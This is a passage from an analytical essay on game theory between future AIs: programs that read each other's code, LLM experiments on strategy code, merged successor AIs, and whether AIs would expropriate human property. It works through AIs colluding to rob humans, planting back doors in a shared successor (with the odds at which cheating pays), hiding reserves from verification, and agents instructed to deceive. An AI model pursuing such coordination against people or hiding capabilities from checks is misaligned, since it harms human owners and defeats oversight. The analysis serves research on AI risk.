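The two AIs may not have to switch at the same moment. Suppose both have the protecting program, and A replaces its own with an *opportunist*, which joins a robbery if it can prove that the other AI will join too, and otherwise leaves everyone alone. A loses nothing by the change, because the opportunist leaves everyone alone when it meets B's protecting program, and both AIs still get 10. B can later make the same change, also without loss. Two opportunists are FairBots that cooperate by robbing the human, so by Löb's theorem each proves that the other will join, and the robbery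 goes ahead.

To prevent this, a protecting program would have to judge others by what they would do with different partners. It could check whether the other AI's program would rob the human if it had a willing accomplice, and attack if so. PrudentBot already includes a similar test, which checks how its partner would treat a third program. With this test, A would lose at least 5 by installing the opportunist. But both AIs could still agree to drop the test.

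Giving the human a program would not necessarily protect their property. The folk theorem guarantees each player only what the others can't take from it. If the AIs can take everything, an equilibrium can leave the human with nothing. But if the human could keep 4 units safe whatever the AIs did, every equilibrium would leave them with at least 4.

### How much must the programs see?

The theory so far assumes that each program sees all of the other's code. Duclaux and colleagues studied what happens when programs see less of each other's code. They first worked out how every pair from a set of eight programs would behave, and checked the results in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof. Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the proofs, which run to about 159,000 lines. For two pairs, the outcome depends on the open question about how long it takes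 to prove that a search has failed, so Duclaux and colleagues analysed both possibilities.

With full transparency, the eight programs have equilibria in which both players always cooperate, equilibria in which both always raid, and one in between. The version of FairBot with a limit on its proofs is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations in which programs with higher payoffs become more common. All the populations ended in full cooperation under one answer to the open question, and 95.9% did under the other.

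Each program then received only a clue about which of the eight it faced. It held back if the clue made it likely enough that the other program was one it would respect. Transparency here is the share of the initial uncertainty that the clue removes, from 0 to 100%.

Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency rose. When programs required 80% confidence, every equilibrium at 47% transparency consisted of mutual raiding. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required only 50% confidence needed 14% transparency, and those that required certainty needed full transparency. These figures depend on the eight programs and on the kind of clue. With clues based on similarities in the code instead of behaviour, 7% transparency was enough for programs that required 50% confidence.

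A more general theorem in the same paper covers games where each player can always change what its program does without changing what the other player sees. The only stable outcomes are then those of the ordinary game without code, leaving aside players who choose programs at random. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual raiding. Even a large amount of information about a program is therefore useless if the player can still change what the program does unseen. Duclaux and colleagues give the example of testing a program on a fixed set of inputs, which doesn't show how it behaves on others. Hidden machines, which attestation can't rule out, create the same problem.

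### Language models as readers and writers of code

People have found it hard to write programs that analyse other programs. In an open tournament in 2013, entrants submitted programs that could read each other's code, and the top three programs ignored their opponents' code and played at random (Glass 2026, *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*). Language models are much better suited to the task.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested models on 239 programs that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each model read a program and predicted whether the program would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with comments and informative names removed from the code. It was still right 84% of the time when every name was replaced with a meaningless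 string, so it was largely following the logic of the code. Models did worse on programs that made random choices.

An error rate of one in eight would be alarming if an AI could lose its data centre through any one error. Much stronger models have appeared since 2025, so the rate is probably lower now. But these programs came from a public library, and the people who wrote them had no reason to disguise them, whereas an AI planning a theft would try to write code that others misread.

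Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents write programs for repeated games. All the agents used the model Kimi K2, but some only had to maximise their score, some had to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some had to deceive where it helped. Two agents each wrote a program, and the programs played each other for ten rounds. The agents then read each other's code and wrote new programs, and this cycle ran ten times in all. One game was the prisoner's dilemma. In the other, two players collected coins on a grid, and a player lost 2 points whenever the opponent took a coin of that player's colour.

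Cooperative agents lost a few points to the others, and deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. The researchers then used the average scores to simulate a population in which successful types spread. In the coin game, the plain score-maximisers drove out the other two types. In the prisoner's dilemma, an all-cooperative population and an all-deceptive one were both stable.

These games are weak evidence about program equilibrium, because it depends on programs reading each other's code and the agents made little use of that ability. Their programs examined the opponent's code much less after the first of the ten matches. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents settled on simple strategies such as tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move and works without reading code. Each match had ten rounds, so repetition alone could sustain cooperation, as it did among the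 better models in CoopEval.

### Strategies that defend a third party

Glass tested strategies that, like the protecting program, react to how others treat the defenceless. In its game, a "dictator" receives 60 units and either shares them equally with a recipient or keeps them all. Each strategy is a short document in ordinary English, and the dictator's decision can depend on the recipient's document. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both documents and decides what the dictator's requires. Each of nine strategies played both roles against every strategy, including itself, which produced 81 decisions. Two other models judged the same decisions and agreed with Claude on at least 96% of them.

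The highest score went to Mirror, which shares with anyone who would share with it. Next came two strategies that also look at third parties:

- **Cooperation coalition** shares with cooperative strategies but takes from those that share with everyone, because they reward takers.
- **Chivalry** treats each recipient as that recipient would treat someone who always shares.

The strategy that always shares came eighth, and the one that always takes came last. Cooperation coalition takes from unconditional sharers and Chivalry defends them, so the two punish each other. Two conditionally cooperative strategies can therefore still conflict over how to treat a third.

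A player can lose points by robbing unconditional sharers if others retaliate on their behalf. Glass assumes that extra units matter less to a player that already has many, so a dictator gains only 0.68 points by taking instead of sharing, while a recipient loses 3.43 if a dictator refuses to share. Robbing unconditional sharers therefore raises a player's score only if there are more than about five of them for every Chivalry player that will retaliate.

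Glass then simulated populations in which successful strategies spread quickly, starting from 2,000 random mixtures. About 80% ended with Cooperation coalition, Mirror and one other conditional strategy each making up a third of the population, and almost no unconditional sharers. In the other 20%, Chivalry survived and so did the sharers it defended. To survive, Chivalry needed an initial share of roughly 10% plus 1.3 times Cooperation coalition's initial share. The outcome that protects sharers disappeared if about 11% of the strategies' authors cared only about everyone's total payoff instead of their own. Once few takers are left, the two outcomes produce almost the same total, so these authors have little reason to prefer the one that protects sharers.

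Glass chose the nine strategies, and a different set could change these percentages. The more general result is that a norm of protecting the harmless can sustain itself among self-interested players, but usually loses to a norm of exploiting the harmless unless it starts out common. The defenceless may also fare worse in reality than in the game. In the game, unconditional sharers still give away half of what they receive whenever they are dictators, and if their strategy dies out, the players using it can choose another. People living on their savings would have less to give and might have no other strategy.

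### From short programs to networks and physical property

FairBot fits in a few lines of code, but a modern AI is a network with billions of weights. Cooper and colleagues note that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of such a network, and researchers still can't inspect one well enough to rule out a hidden goal. Because FairBot raids whenever it fails to find a proof, it would raid even a network that was going to respect it, if that network was too complicated to analyse.

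Simulation avoids the need for proof, but B would need a full copy of A's network and of the information A would have when deciding. A would have good reason to refuse, because B could keep the copy, put it to work or search it for weaknesses. Running the simulation in an enclave would deny B access to the copy, but the AIs would still have to prevent each network from detecting that it was being simulated.

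A short program controlling each AI's machines, like the Airlock, would avoid both problems, because the theorems would then apply to the program rather than the network. Each network would choose its program, much as the players do in Tennenholtz's game, and would then have to leave it alone. The game also assumes that a program's output is the only move its player can make, which is reasonable for a transfer on a ledger but not for an AI with other machines.

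Fearon's commitment problem also remains, because the folk theorem's guarantee depends on how much damage the players can do to each other. In the example with the human, a fight leaves each AI with at most 5, so the threat of a fight is enough to keep both to an agreement that gives each of them 10. If A builds enough robots to get 12 from a fight, the threat no longer deters it, and an agreement that gives it only 10 will fail as soon as A can replace its program.

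## Merged goals and jointly built successors

An agreement between programs fails once one side can gain by replacing its program. Two AIs could remove that danger by designing a single new AI, a jointly built successor, then handing it everything they owned and shutting down. The successor would have a merged utility function, which is one goal built from both of theirs. With bonds, attestation or programs that read code, A keeps its property and tries to protect it from B, whereas a merger abolishes their separate property and leaves neither with anything to take from the other.

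### Trading or merging

Dai (2008) set out this idea in *trade or merge?* by comparing AIs with companies. Two companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these costs but face higher agency costs, the losses that arise for as long as the company exists because managers and employees look after their own interests instead of the owners'.

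Dai argues that two AIs could merge by building a third that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions, then transferring all their information and physical assets to it. Since the new AI would pursue exactly the goal they had agreed on, nobody would need to supervise it. They would have to check it only once, while building it, and Dai expects this to be much easier than finding out what code an existing AI is running. AIs that can't merge might each rewrite themselves to pursue the combined goal and have a trusted third party verify the change.

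If this is right, Dai suggests, any society of AIs may voluntarily merge into a singleton, a single agent in control of everything. Groups that need a trusted third party to merge might stop at two blocs, because no third party would be left. Dai's later claim that AIs would have no reason to use laws among themselves rests on the same ability to merge.

In *The Hour I First Believed*, Alexander (2018) imagines an AI from Earth that wants to turn the universe into paperclips meeting an alien AI that wants to turn it into thumbtacks. A war would waste resources, might leave the winner too weak to resist somebody else, and might provoke the loser into destroying everything. If both can foresee that the paperclip AI would have a 60% chance of winning, they can instead rewrite themselves as one AI that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. The *Values handshakes* page on LessWrong,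 a forum where people discuss AI, quotes this example at length.

Alexander thinks merging has advantages over signing a treaty to divide the universe, which the AIs could also do. The merged AI can put each resource to its best use without trading. It can also present "a completely unified front" to a third party, which helps the two AIs but hurts any outsider who hoped to play them off against each other.

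### The price of peace

Suppose A and B compete for 100 units of resources, and each values every unit equally. If they fight, A wins with probability 0.9 and the fight destroys 20 units. A then expects 0.9 × 80 = 72 units and B expects 0.1 × 80 = 8. A 90–10 settlement is better for both, as is any other split that gives A more than 72 and less than 92 units.

Alexander would divide the resources in proportion to each side's chance of winning, which gives 90–10. Another well-known rule, from the mathematician John Nash, picks the settlement that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over fighting. Here that is 82–18, which splits equally the 20 units that war would have destroyed. B does better under Nash's rule because it would lose only 2 units on average to the destruction, while A would lose 18.

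Neither settlement is self-enforcing. A could accept the 90–10 split, wait for B to disarm, and take the remaining 10 units. Dai has pointed out a similar problem with drawing lots for all 100 units, with a 90% chance for A. If A lost the draw, it could fight anyway and win 90% of the time, so it would end up with everything 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 99% of the time.

A merger would prevent this. It would also solve the commitment problem when one side is growing stronger, which bonds and attestation can't do. Suppose A and B are equally strong this year, so that each expects 40 units from a war, but next year A will win with probability 0.9. Even if A promises B half of everything, B knows that A could expect 72 from a war next year and would then accept nothing less, leaving B at most 28. B therefore does better to attack now and expect 40. If they merge this year on equal terms, no separate A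 will exist next year to break the promise. The successor will also own the machines it builds later, which attestation couldn't cover.

### Harsanyi's weighted sum

The usual formula for a merged goal comes from the economist John Harsanyi:

*U* = *w*<sub>A</sub>*U*<sub>A</sub> + *w*<sub>B</sub>*U*<sub>B</sub>

Here *U*<sub>A</sub> and *U*<sub>B</sub> are the two utility functions, and the weights *w*<sub>A</sub> and *w*<sub>B</sub> are at least zero and add up to one. Critch and Russell (2017) describe the theorem behind this weighted sum in *Servant of Many Masters*. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for another. If A and B agree on how likely each policy is to lead to each outcome, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises such a sum for some fixed pair of weights.

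A graph shows why, if each available policy is a point with A's expected utility on one axis and B's on the other. The parties can choose between policies at random, which fills in the straight line between any two points, so the set of points has no dents. A ruler pushed against the set's upper right edge can therefore touch any point on that edge, and the ruler's slope gives the ratio of the weights.

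Tomasik's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* gives a numerical example. Deep ecologists want to keep wild nature as it is, while animal welfarists want to end the suffering in it, even if that means eliminating most habitats. The two sides are racing to build powerful AI, and the winner will control the future. Each side scores total victory as 100 and total defeat as 0. The ecologists have an 80% chance of winning, so without a deal their expected score is 80 and the welfarists' is 20.

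A deal can raise both scores even if fighting wastes no resources, because the two goals aren't exact opposites. The welfarists could start with the animals the ecologists care about least, such as insects. Tomasik supposes that if the welfarists get a score of *x*, the ecologists can still get 100 − *x*²/100. Nash's rule then gives the welfarists about 34 and the ecologists about 88.

A successor would choose this compromise if the ecologists' weight were about 0.6 and the welfarists' about 0.4. These weights differ a good deal from the odds of winning. They also depend on the units each side uses to score outcomes, so a weight of 0.4 does not give the welfarists a claim to 40% of the property. If the welfarists scored victory as 200 instead of 100, the successor would have to give each of their points half as much weight to reach the same compromise.

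### When a weighted sum leaves one side with nothing

The formula behaves badly when both goals are linear in resources, meaning that every extra unit is worth as much as the last. Suppose the successor devotes *a* of the 100 units to A's goal and the rest to B's. It then maximises

*w*<sub>A</sub>*a* + *w*<sub>B</sub>(100 − *a*) = 100*w*<sub>B</sub> + (*w*<sub>A</sub> − *w*<sub>B</sub>)*a*.

If A's weight is larger, each unit moved to A's goal raises the total, so the successor gives that goal everything. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, a 90–10 split scores 82 and giving A everything scores 90. B would refuse this merger, because it would get nothing and expects 8 from a war. With equal weights, every split scores 50, so the successor has no reason to prefer 90–10 to any other. Alexander's 60–40 mix therefore can't come from weighting two linear goals at 0.6 and 0.4. A successor with those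 weights would make thumbtacks only from materials at least one and a half times as good for thumbtacks as for paperclips.

Dai had found a similar problem two months after making the original proposal. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008), one AI wants at least 60% of the universe turned into paperclips, another wants at least 60% turned into staples, and neither cares about anything else. They can't both succeed, and if they fight or divide the universe equally, both may fail. An AI that maximised the sum of their goals would pursue whichever was more likely to succeed, even if the chances were 51% and 50%. If the AIs knew these chances beforehand, the one with the goal less likely to succeed would refuse to merge.

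Both AIs might accept an AI that tossed a coin between the goals. But in standard decision theory a gamble is worth the average of its possible results, so it can't be worth more than the best of them. The coin toss scores 50.5% and paperclips score 51%, so a rational successor would refuse to toss. Dai concluded that two rational AIs might be willing to merge only into an "irrational" one.

A and B could avoid this problem by drawing the weights at random. With probability 0.9, the successor would care only about A's goal, and otherwise only about B's. A then expects 90 units and B expects 10. The draw has to come after the handover, since otherwise A could fight whenever it lost. The successor would make the draw first and then act as an ordinary maximiser with a fixed goal, so the irrationality Dai worried about would last only until the draw.

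A and B would also need a draw that neither could rig. Each could commit cryptographically to a secret digit, and then both would reveal their digits. They would add the digits, and B would win if the last digit of the sum was 0. If either had chosen its digit at random, the other couldn't influence the result.

Splitting resources between goals with diminishing returns doesn't require a lottery. If A and B each value resources by their square root, so that four times the resources are worth only twice as much, weights of 0.75 and 0.25 produce exactly a 90–10 split. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, suggests making tiny adjustments to linear goals so that they behave this way. Some AIs might instead have increasing returns, like one Tomasik imagines that values a happy brain by the square of its size, so that half the universe is worth only a quarter as much as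 the whole. Such an AI would prefer an even chance of everything to a certain half, and a lottery over weights would give it that gamble without a war.

### Bets between AIs that disagree

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the parties share the same beliefs. Dai's 2008 post shows how a merger can fail if they don't. Two AIs find a locked safe, and each try at the combination costs a dollar. Each AI values the contents at 3 and the best other use of a dollar at 2. Each is 90% sure that it knows the combination, but they have different combinations in mind. If they stayed separate, each would try its own combination, expecting a value of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45% chance. It would value an attempt at only 1.35 and leave the safe alone, so the two AIs would refuse to merge.

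Critch found the rule that a successor should follow instead. It should use each party's own beliefs to judge how well a plan serves that party, and over time it should give more weight to whichever party predicts better. In symbols, once the successor has observed *o*, the weights stand in the ratio

*w*<sub>A</sub>P<sub>A</sub>(*o*) : *w*<sub>B</sub>P<sub>B</sub>(*o*),

where P<sub>A</sub>(*o*) is the probability that A gave to that observation in advance. Every Pareto-optimal policy follows this rule for some pair of starting weights. When the parties share the same beliefs, the ratio never changes, and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's.

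Critch and Russell illustrate the rule with a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever guessed the colour, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this bet. A robot with fixed weights can't carry out the bet. If a robot following the rule starts with equal weights and sees a red cake, it changes the weights to 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 27 and cutting it scores 20, so Alice gets it all.

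The same rule would fix the merger in the example of the safe. The successor would try both combinations, and whichever AI had been right would benefit from the contents.

Over many observations, small differences in skill can shift nearly all the weight to the better predictor. Suppose A and B start with equal weight, and the successor then observes ten independent events, to each of which A had given a probability of 80% and B 50%. The ratio of A's weight to B's becomes 1.6<sup>10</sup>, or about 110 to 1, and B's weight falls from 50% to less than 1%. B agreed to this way of setting the weights because it expected its own predictions to come true.

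AIs could limit such bets by pooling their evidence before they merged, since they would then disagree about less. Critch's theorem applies to parties that know each other's beliefs and still disagree. The theorem also doesn't determine the starting weights. A successor that serves A and ignores B is Pareto-optimal too, so the parties still have to bargain. Critch notes that each would have a reason to exaggerate how well it could do without a deal. This is Fearon's problem of private information, and merging doesn't remove it, because A and B have to agree on terms while they are still separate.

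### Do AIs have goals that can be merged?

All this mathematics assumes each AI has a utility function it can state. Today's neural networks don't come with one, and their goals may not be consistent enough for a single formula to describe.

Dai has replied that AIs wouldn't need a formula. They might isolate the parts of their networks that evaluate outcomes and build a successor that maximises a weighted average of those parts' outputs. Failing that, they could negotiate over the successor's values in ordinary terms, as people do when they draw up a constitution. Dai also expects competition to favour AIs whose goals are easy to separate out, since they could gain by merging.

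The reply shows that AIs could merge without explicit utility functions, but they would have less assurance about the result. An AI that can't say precisely what it wants can't prove that the successor wants the right mixture. It would have to judge the successor by its behaviour, much as people judge AIs now. It is also uncertain whether competition would help, because an AI with a simple, separable goal might be worse at other things.

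Assadi doubts that merging has any use at all. In the AXRP interview, he compares it to averaging the weights of two neural networks of the same size, which he says nobody does. He suspects that people discuss merging because it sounds cool. He would rather simulate a possible business partner in a thousand scenarios to see whether the partner would commit fraud. Filan mentions research on combining networks in this way, but agrees that simulation is the clearer example of a useful new ability.

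Dai proposed that AIs build something new to pursue a goal they had agreed on, so the comparison with averaging two networks doesn't fit. Averaging blends the numbers inside the networks, with unpredictable effects on the result's goals. Dai's proposal would clearly be useful whenever the alternative is a war that destroys 20 units out of 100. A can learn from a simulation that B is honest today, but that can't stop B from changing once it is stronger. Assadi's argument is stronger for everyday business, because two AIs that trade electricity for computing time have little reason to give up their separate existence if a bond or the prospect of future trade already keeps them honest.

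### The handover

A merger has to be enforced until it is complete, and Dai's later account of the process has several points at which one side might cheat:

1. A and B bargain over the successor's goal and design.
2. They build it together, each watching the other's work.
3. Each transfers its assets to the successor.
4. Each shuts down.

At the third step, B could keep its robots after A had given up its own. Dai's solution is a fallback in the successor's program. If B fails to transfer its assets, the successor acts exactly as A would have, and if A fails, it acts as B would have. A can then go first without losing anything, since B gains nothing by openly refusing.

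The fallback doesn't rule out a hidden reserve. B could transfer every machine A knew about and keep a copy of itself on others. Attestation has the same weakness, though it may matter less with the fallback because the successor would control nearly everything and could search for the copy. A small reserve would still be dangerous if it could grow unnoticed or sabotage the successor.

Shutting down is also easier for some AIs than for others. An AI that wants the universe to contain more paperclips loses nothing by shutting down if the successor will make them. An AI that wants to make the paperclips itself, or to keep existing, would have to get that written into the merged goal.

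### Hidden flaws in a shared successor

The second step is probably the hardest. Dai expected that AIs would find it easier to build a new AI together than to check one that already exists, and this seems right for ordinary software. *How could AIs see each other's source code?* describes what checking an existing machine might involve. An AI could attach instruments to another's processor, copy its memory, reconstruct the program from the copy, and then try to prove things about it. That problem is hard and unsolved, but AIs could avoid most of it by watching each line of a new program as it is added.

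Watching the successor being built helps much less if it is a neural network, because both AIs could inspect all the training data and still not know what goal the training had produced. When Marcellino, a contributor to LessWrong, raised the difficulty of proving things about networks, another contributor replied that AIs well into rapid self-improvement may no longer be neural networks. But the first AIs with reason to fear each other might have to reach an agreement before then.

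One party could also plant a back door, as Assadi warned, so that the successor served the planter alone. The temptation depends on the terms. Under the 90–10 settlement, B gets 10 if it is honest. If it plants a back door that A misses, it gets 100, and if A finds the flaw and they go to war, it expects 8. With a probability *q* that A misses the flaw, cheating pays B when

100*q* + 8(1 − *q*) > 10,

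which is true whenever *q* is above about 2%. A has much more to lose, and cheating pays it only if *q* is above 64%. The stronger party therefore has more to fear from a hidden flaw, although it may also be better at finding one. A could reduce the danger by offering B more. Under Nash's 82–18 settlement, B needs a chance of about 11% before cheating pays.

An AI that couldn't search a design that thoroughly would have to refuse the merger or insist on a successor simple enough to check. For instance, A and B might pool their machines under a short program like the Airlock and both go on existing. They would lose some of the gains from merging, since they would again have separate interests, but neither would have to trust a mind it couldn't inspect.

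### What weight would people get?

Tomasik thinks compromises are "necessarily weighted by power", however unfair this seems. Suppose people had a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning a war over the 100 units, and could destroy only 0.2 units by fighting. They would expect to get about 0.1 units from the war. Splitting the units in proportion to each side's odds of winning would also give them 0.1 units, while Nash's rule would give them about 0.2. If the successor maximised a weighted sum of linear goals and people's weight were 0.001, they would get nothing.

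People might not be offered a place in the merger. The AIs could merge with each other first, leaving people to face a single opponent that held everything the AIs had owned. If people joined but insisted on using their own beliefs, Critch's rule would shift weight away from them each time the AIs predicted better. They could prevent this by adopting the AIs' forecasts, but that would take a great deal of trust. They also could not check the proposed successor themselves.

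People would do better if one of the merging AIs already cared about them. Suppose one of the 100 units belongs to people, and B values their keeping it as much as it values 20 units for its own use. With weights of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, leaving the unit with its owners adds 0.1 × 20 = 2 to the successor's total, while using it for A's goal would add only 0.9. People therefore keep their unit, and the other 99 go to A's goal. B would accept these terms because the merger gives it a value of 20, while a war would give it a one-in-ten chance of getting 79 units for itself and letting people keep theirs, worth 0.1 × (79 + 20) = 9.9 on average. A would accept too, since it gets 99 from the merger and would average 72 from a war.

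In this example, a minority party's concern for people survives the merger because it is strong and takes few resources to satisfy. If B had valued people keeping their unit less than nine times as much as using it itself, the successor would have taken it. Tomasik makes a similar point about the distant future, when keeping present-day humanity alive would take very little of the cosmos's resources. But A could exploit B's concern by threatening people to get better terms.

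A successor that wanted people to live well might still not respect what they own. It might feed and house everyone while ignoring every title deed and share certificate. If all the AIs had joined the merger, the successor would have no rivals and so no use for property law, and people would keep only what its goal gave it reason to leave them.

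## Whether enforcement among insiders removes the fear of being next

AIs that don't merge remain separate owners, and the others could later rob any one of them. The bypass argument's third premise is that technical agreements protect the AIs that are parties to them (insiders), however those AIs treat outsiders. The example of two AIs and a human supports this for a single encounter, since the AIs were safe from each other while they robbed the human. But an AI that saves property wants to keep it for the AI's whole existence, and the AI may not stay strong that long.

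### The argument from later obsolescence

In the AXRP interview, Assadi imagines a future with humans and three types of AI. Type A is more able than humans, type B more able than A, and type C the most able. All three do useful work, while humans live on what they own. Assadi thinks that if the AIs strip humans of their property, type A will see that it could be next.

Filan doubted that A would worry, because the AIs could draw an obvious line between those who do useful work and those who do none, and A would be on the safe side. Assadi replied that progress will probably make A obsolete too, and A will then own property and do nothing useful, like the humans it helped to rob. Anyone who expects to stop working, including A, therefore has reason to worry about a rule that protects only those who work.

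Suppose, for example, that A would get 1 unit as its share of the property taken from humans, and that it expects to own 50 units when it becomes obsolete. If robbing humans raises the chance that later AIs will rob A by 20 percentage points, A loses 10 units on average to gain 1. A rise of 2 points would be enough to cancel the gain. Assadi expects AIs to end up with most property whatever people do, so each AI may well have much more to lose than to gain.

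A reliable guarantee would reverse the calculation. Suppose B and C bind themselves never to take A's savings, and the promise holds in nine out of ten cases where they would otherwise have robbed A. The extra risk falls from 20 percentage points to 2, and A's expected loss falls from 10 units to 1. If the promise is more reliable than that, A does better by joining the robbery. On these figures, the third premise requires a guarantee that is more than 90% reliable and still works after A has become useless.

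Assadi also considered the objection that AIs might never become obsolete because they could keep being upgraded, and asked why people couldn't be upgraded too. Filan answered that developers can design an AI to be easy to upgrade, but nobody designed the human brain. That seems right, though an AI that had to pay for its upgrades would still have reason to protect its savings.

Progress might also stop once AIs had found the best possible designs, but Assadi thinks changes in fashion or in the best way to run a company could still make some AIs useless. Even if A had only a 10% chance of becoming obsolete, it would lose 0.1 × 10 = 1 unit on average by robbing humans, exactly what it stood to gain.

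A known end to progress would do more damage. The last generation of AIs would have no successors to fear, so it could safely rob the generation before it. That generation would expect to lose its property whatever it did, so it would have no reason for restraint either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier generation, back to the present one. Cooperation in repeated games can break down in this way when the players know which round is the last.

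Filan also applied the argument to people. Those who expect stronger AIs have a similar reason to treat animals well, to set those AIs an example, yet Filan's impression is that most people who work on AI risk are not vegetarians. Assadi answered that most of humanity has never thought about the matter, and that animals don't respect one another's lives, so people have no shared rule to break. The first answer doesn't cover people who work on AI risk. A better explanation may be that one person's diet has almost no effect on how future AIs will behave. But a single AI in a large population could reason the same way about its own part in a robbery.

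A few AIs robbing people might be enough to lead others to do the same. Filan supposes that each AI has a 0.5% chance of robbing people, and that the others have less reason to hold back once one does. If 100 such AIs act independently, the chance that at least one robs people is 39%. Assadi finds this "somewhat concerning", but suggests that AIs might police each other to protect the whole system.

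### How distrust protects the weak

AIs might also leave each other alone because none of them can trust an accomplice. In *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*, Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2008) study groups whose members can't make binding promises. Each member has a fixed amount of power, and any members who together have more than half of the group's power can permanently remove the rest and take over.

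Suppose A has a power of 3, B has 4 and C has 5. Any two can remove the third, but the stronger of the two can then remove the weaker.

| First step | Second step |
|---|---|
| A and B (7) remove C (5) | B removes A |
| A and C (8) remove B (4) | C removes A |
| B and C (9) remove A (3) | C removes B |

The weaker partner would lose everything in each case. It can foresee this, so it refuses to take part, and all three keep what they have without needing a law or any affection for each other. The result doesn't depend on hidden information either. Egorov and Sonin (2026) observe in their survey of the field, *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, that many models of coalitions work the same way when everybody is fully informed.

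Being strong doesn't guarantee safety. If a fourth member, D, has a power of 10, it is stronger than any two of the others together. Nobody will help D remove a third party, because D could then remove its helpers. But A, B and C have a combined power of 12 and know they will be stable without D, so they remove it.

The example shows what commitment changes, but the model was built to explain human politics, and applying it to AIs is an inference. Real politics is also messier than the model, in which everyone knows how strong everyone else is. Egorov and Sonin cite an estimate that coups deposed 205 of 303 authoritarian rulers between 1945 and 2002.

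If A and B can bind each other, B can't turn on A after they have removed C. Both gain, so A no longer has a reason to refuse, and C loses the protection it got from their distrust. The same is true of the other pairs. C could offer A better terms than B does, but if agreements are irreversible, the first pair to sign wins. The safest course for each AI is to get all three to sign one agreement before any two sign without the third.

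Binding promises could also help a strong AI like D, which could join the others if it could bind itself not to turn on them. Such promises can therefore make a larger group of AIs stable, but they can also make it easier for that group to act together against everyone else.

People may never have had this protection. Suppose the fourth member is a human with a power of 0.1. The three AIs can remove the human and remain just as stable as before, even if they can't make promises. In this model, an owner is safe only if removing it would destabilize the remaining group. That counts against the shared-law argument, though not decisively, because the model leaves out the effect of precedent. Hanson and Grace expect one robbery to change what AIs believe about each other. In the model, everyone already knows what everyone else will do, so a robbery wouldn't change anyone's beliefs.

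If A becomes obsolete and its power falls from 3 to 0.5, C's power of 5 exceeds the 4.5 that A and B have together, so C can remove both. B therefore has a selfish reason to keep A's power above 1. But if C can give B a binding promise not to remove it, B no longer needs A.

### Guarantees after a shift in power

A would have to obtain its guarantee while still useful, then rely on that guarantee after it stopped being useful. How likely this is to work depends on the kind of agreement.

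A bond may become too small as the amount at stake grows. Suppose B could once have taken 60 units from A with a 0.8 chance of detection, so a bond of 80 was enough. If A has since saved 600 units, the bond would have to exceed 750. A could have demanded a larger bond while B still needed its work, but an obsolete A has nothing to bargain with. The original contract could require the bond to grow with A's savings, though B would then have to lock up more money as A became less useful to it. A would also depend on whoever ran the ledger. Ethereum's users changed theirs after the attack on The DAO, and stronger AIs could change one to A's disadvantage.

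Mutually readable programs protect A only if the others can't profitably replace them. Once A can neither harm nor help anyone, it is in the same position as the human in the earlier example. B and C can switch together from programs that protect A to programs that rob it, and each then has 14 units instead of 10. Earlier attestations wouldn't help A if B and C ran the new programs on machines they built after making those attestations.

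A merged goal is much more durable. If A, B and C hand everything to a successor that gives A's goal a fixed weight, it doesn't matter that A would have become obsolete, and there is no separate B or C to break the promise. The weight has to be large enough to get A something, and A has to avoid betting it on its own predictions, which are likely to be worse than those of newer AIs. The successor's goal might also drift. Assadi expects an AI's values to change over time because they aren't stored separately from everything else it has learned.

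A merger could therefore remove almost all of A's fear of being next, while bonds and programs would probably leave much of it. But to merge, the AIs would have to accept the risks of building a successor, and those that only wanted to trade might not think it worthwhile.

### AIs that never signed

Even a perfect promise from B and C, extended to everything they build, would not bind an AI that somebody else built later. In the earlier example, A, B and C could hold off a newcomer with a power of 10 because their combined power was 12. If the newcomer reached 13, no agreement among the three could protect them.

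Assadi's argument is most convincing here. The newcomer can expect a still better AI to overtake it, so it has a reason to leave obsolete owners alone. Similarly, workers pay for the previous generation's pensions expecting the next generation to pay for theirs. The older AIs can't enforce this restraint, but they can avoid setting an example that makes it less likely.

It is hard to know what lesson a newer AI would draw from a robbery of humans. It might conclude that AIs may rob anyone who is useless, including older AIs, or that they may rob anyone who isn't an AI. It might also classify all older AIs with humans. An older AI can't choose which lesson the newer one draws, so its safest rule is one that protects every owner. But an AI confident that its successors would distinguish it from humans could still support a rule that protected only AIs.

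Filan suggested that AIs might one day communicate or coordinate in ways that people can't understand, and then exclude anyone who lacks the ability. Assadi answered that if such leaps in ability are possible, AIs that have made one could fear being excluded by those that make the next. Filan agreed that there is unlikely to be exactly one leap left. The fear would be weaker if AIs thought they had already made the last one.

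### AIs left outside the agreement

Some AIs might be unable to join the others' agreement because they can't afford a bond or because nobody can verify how their networks will behave. These AIs would still need a general law of property, so they would have a reason to defend it.

Weaker AIs could have some influence. Filan imagined an economy in which the best AIs, which never expect to become obsolete, do 60% of the work, weaker AIs do 40%, and humans do none. Assadi argued that if the best AIs robbed humans, the weaker ones would fear being next and might refuse to work for the same wages. Suppose the weaker AIs earn 40% of all income and demand a 5% raise. The best AIs would then have to pay them an extra 2% of all income every year, so robbing humans would be profitable only if human property yielded more than that.

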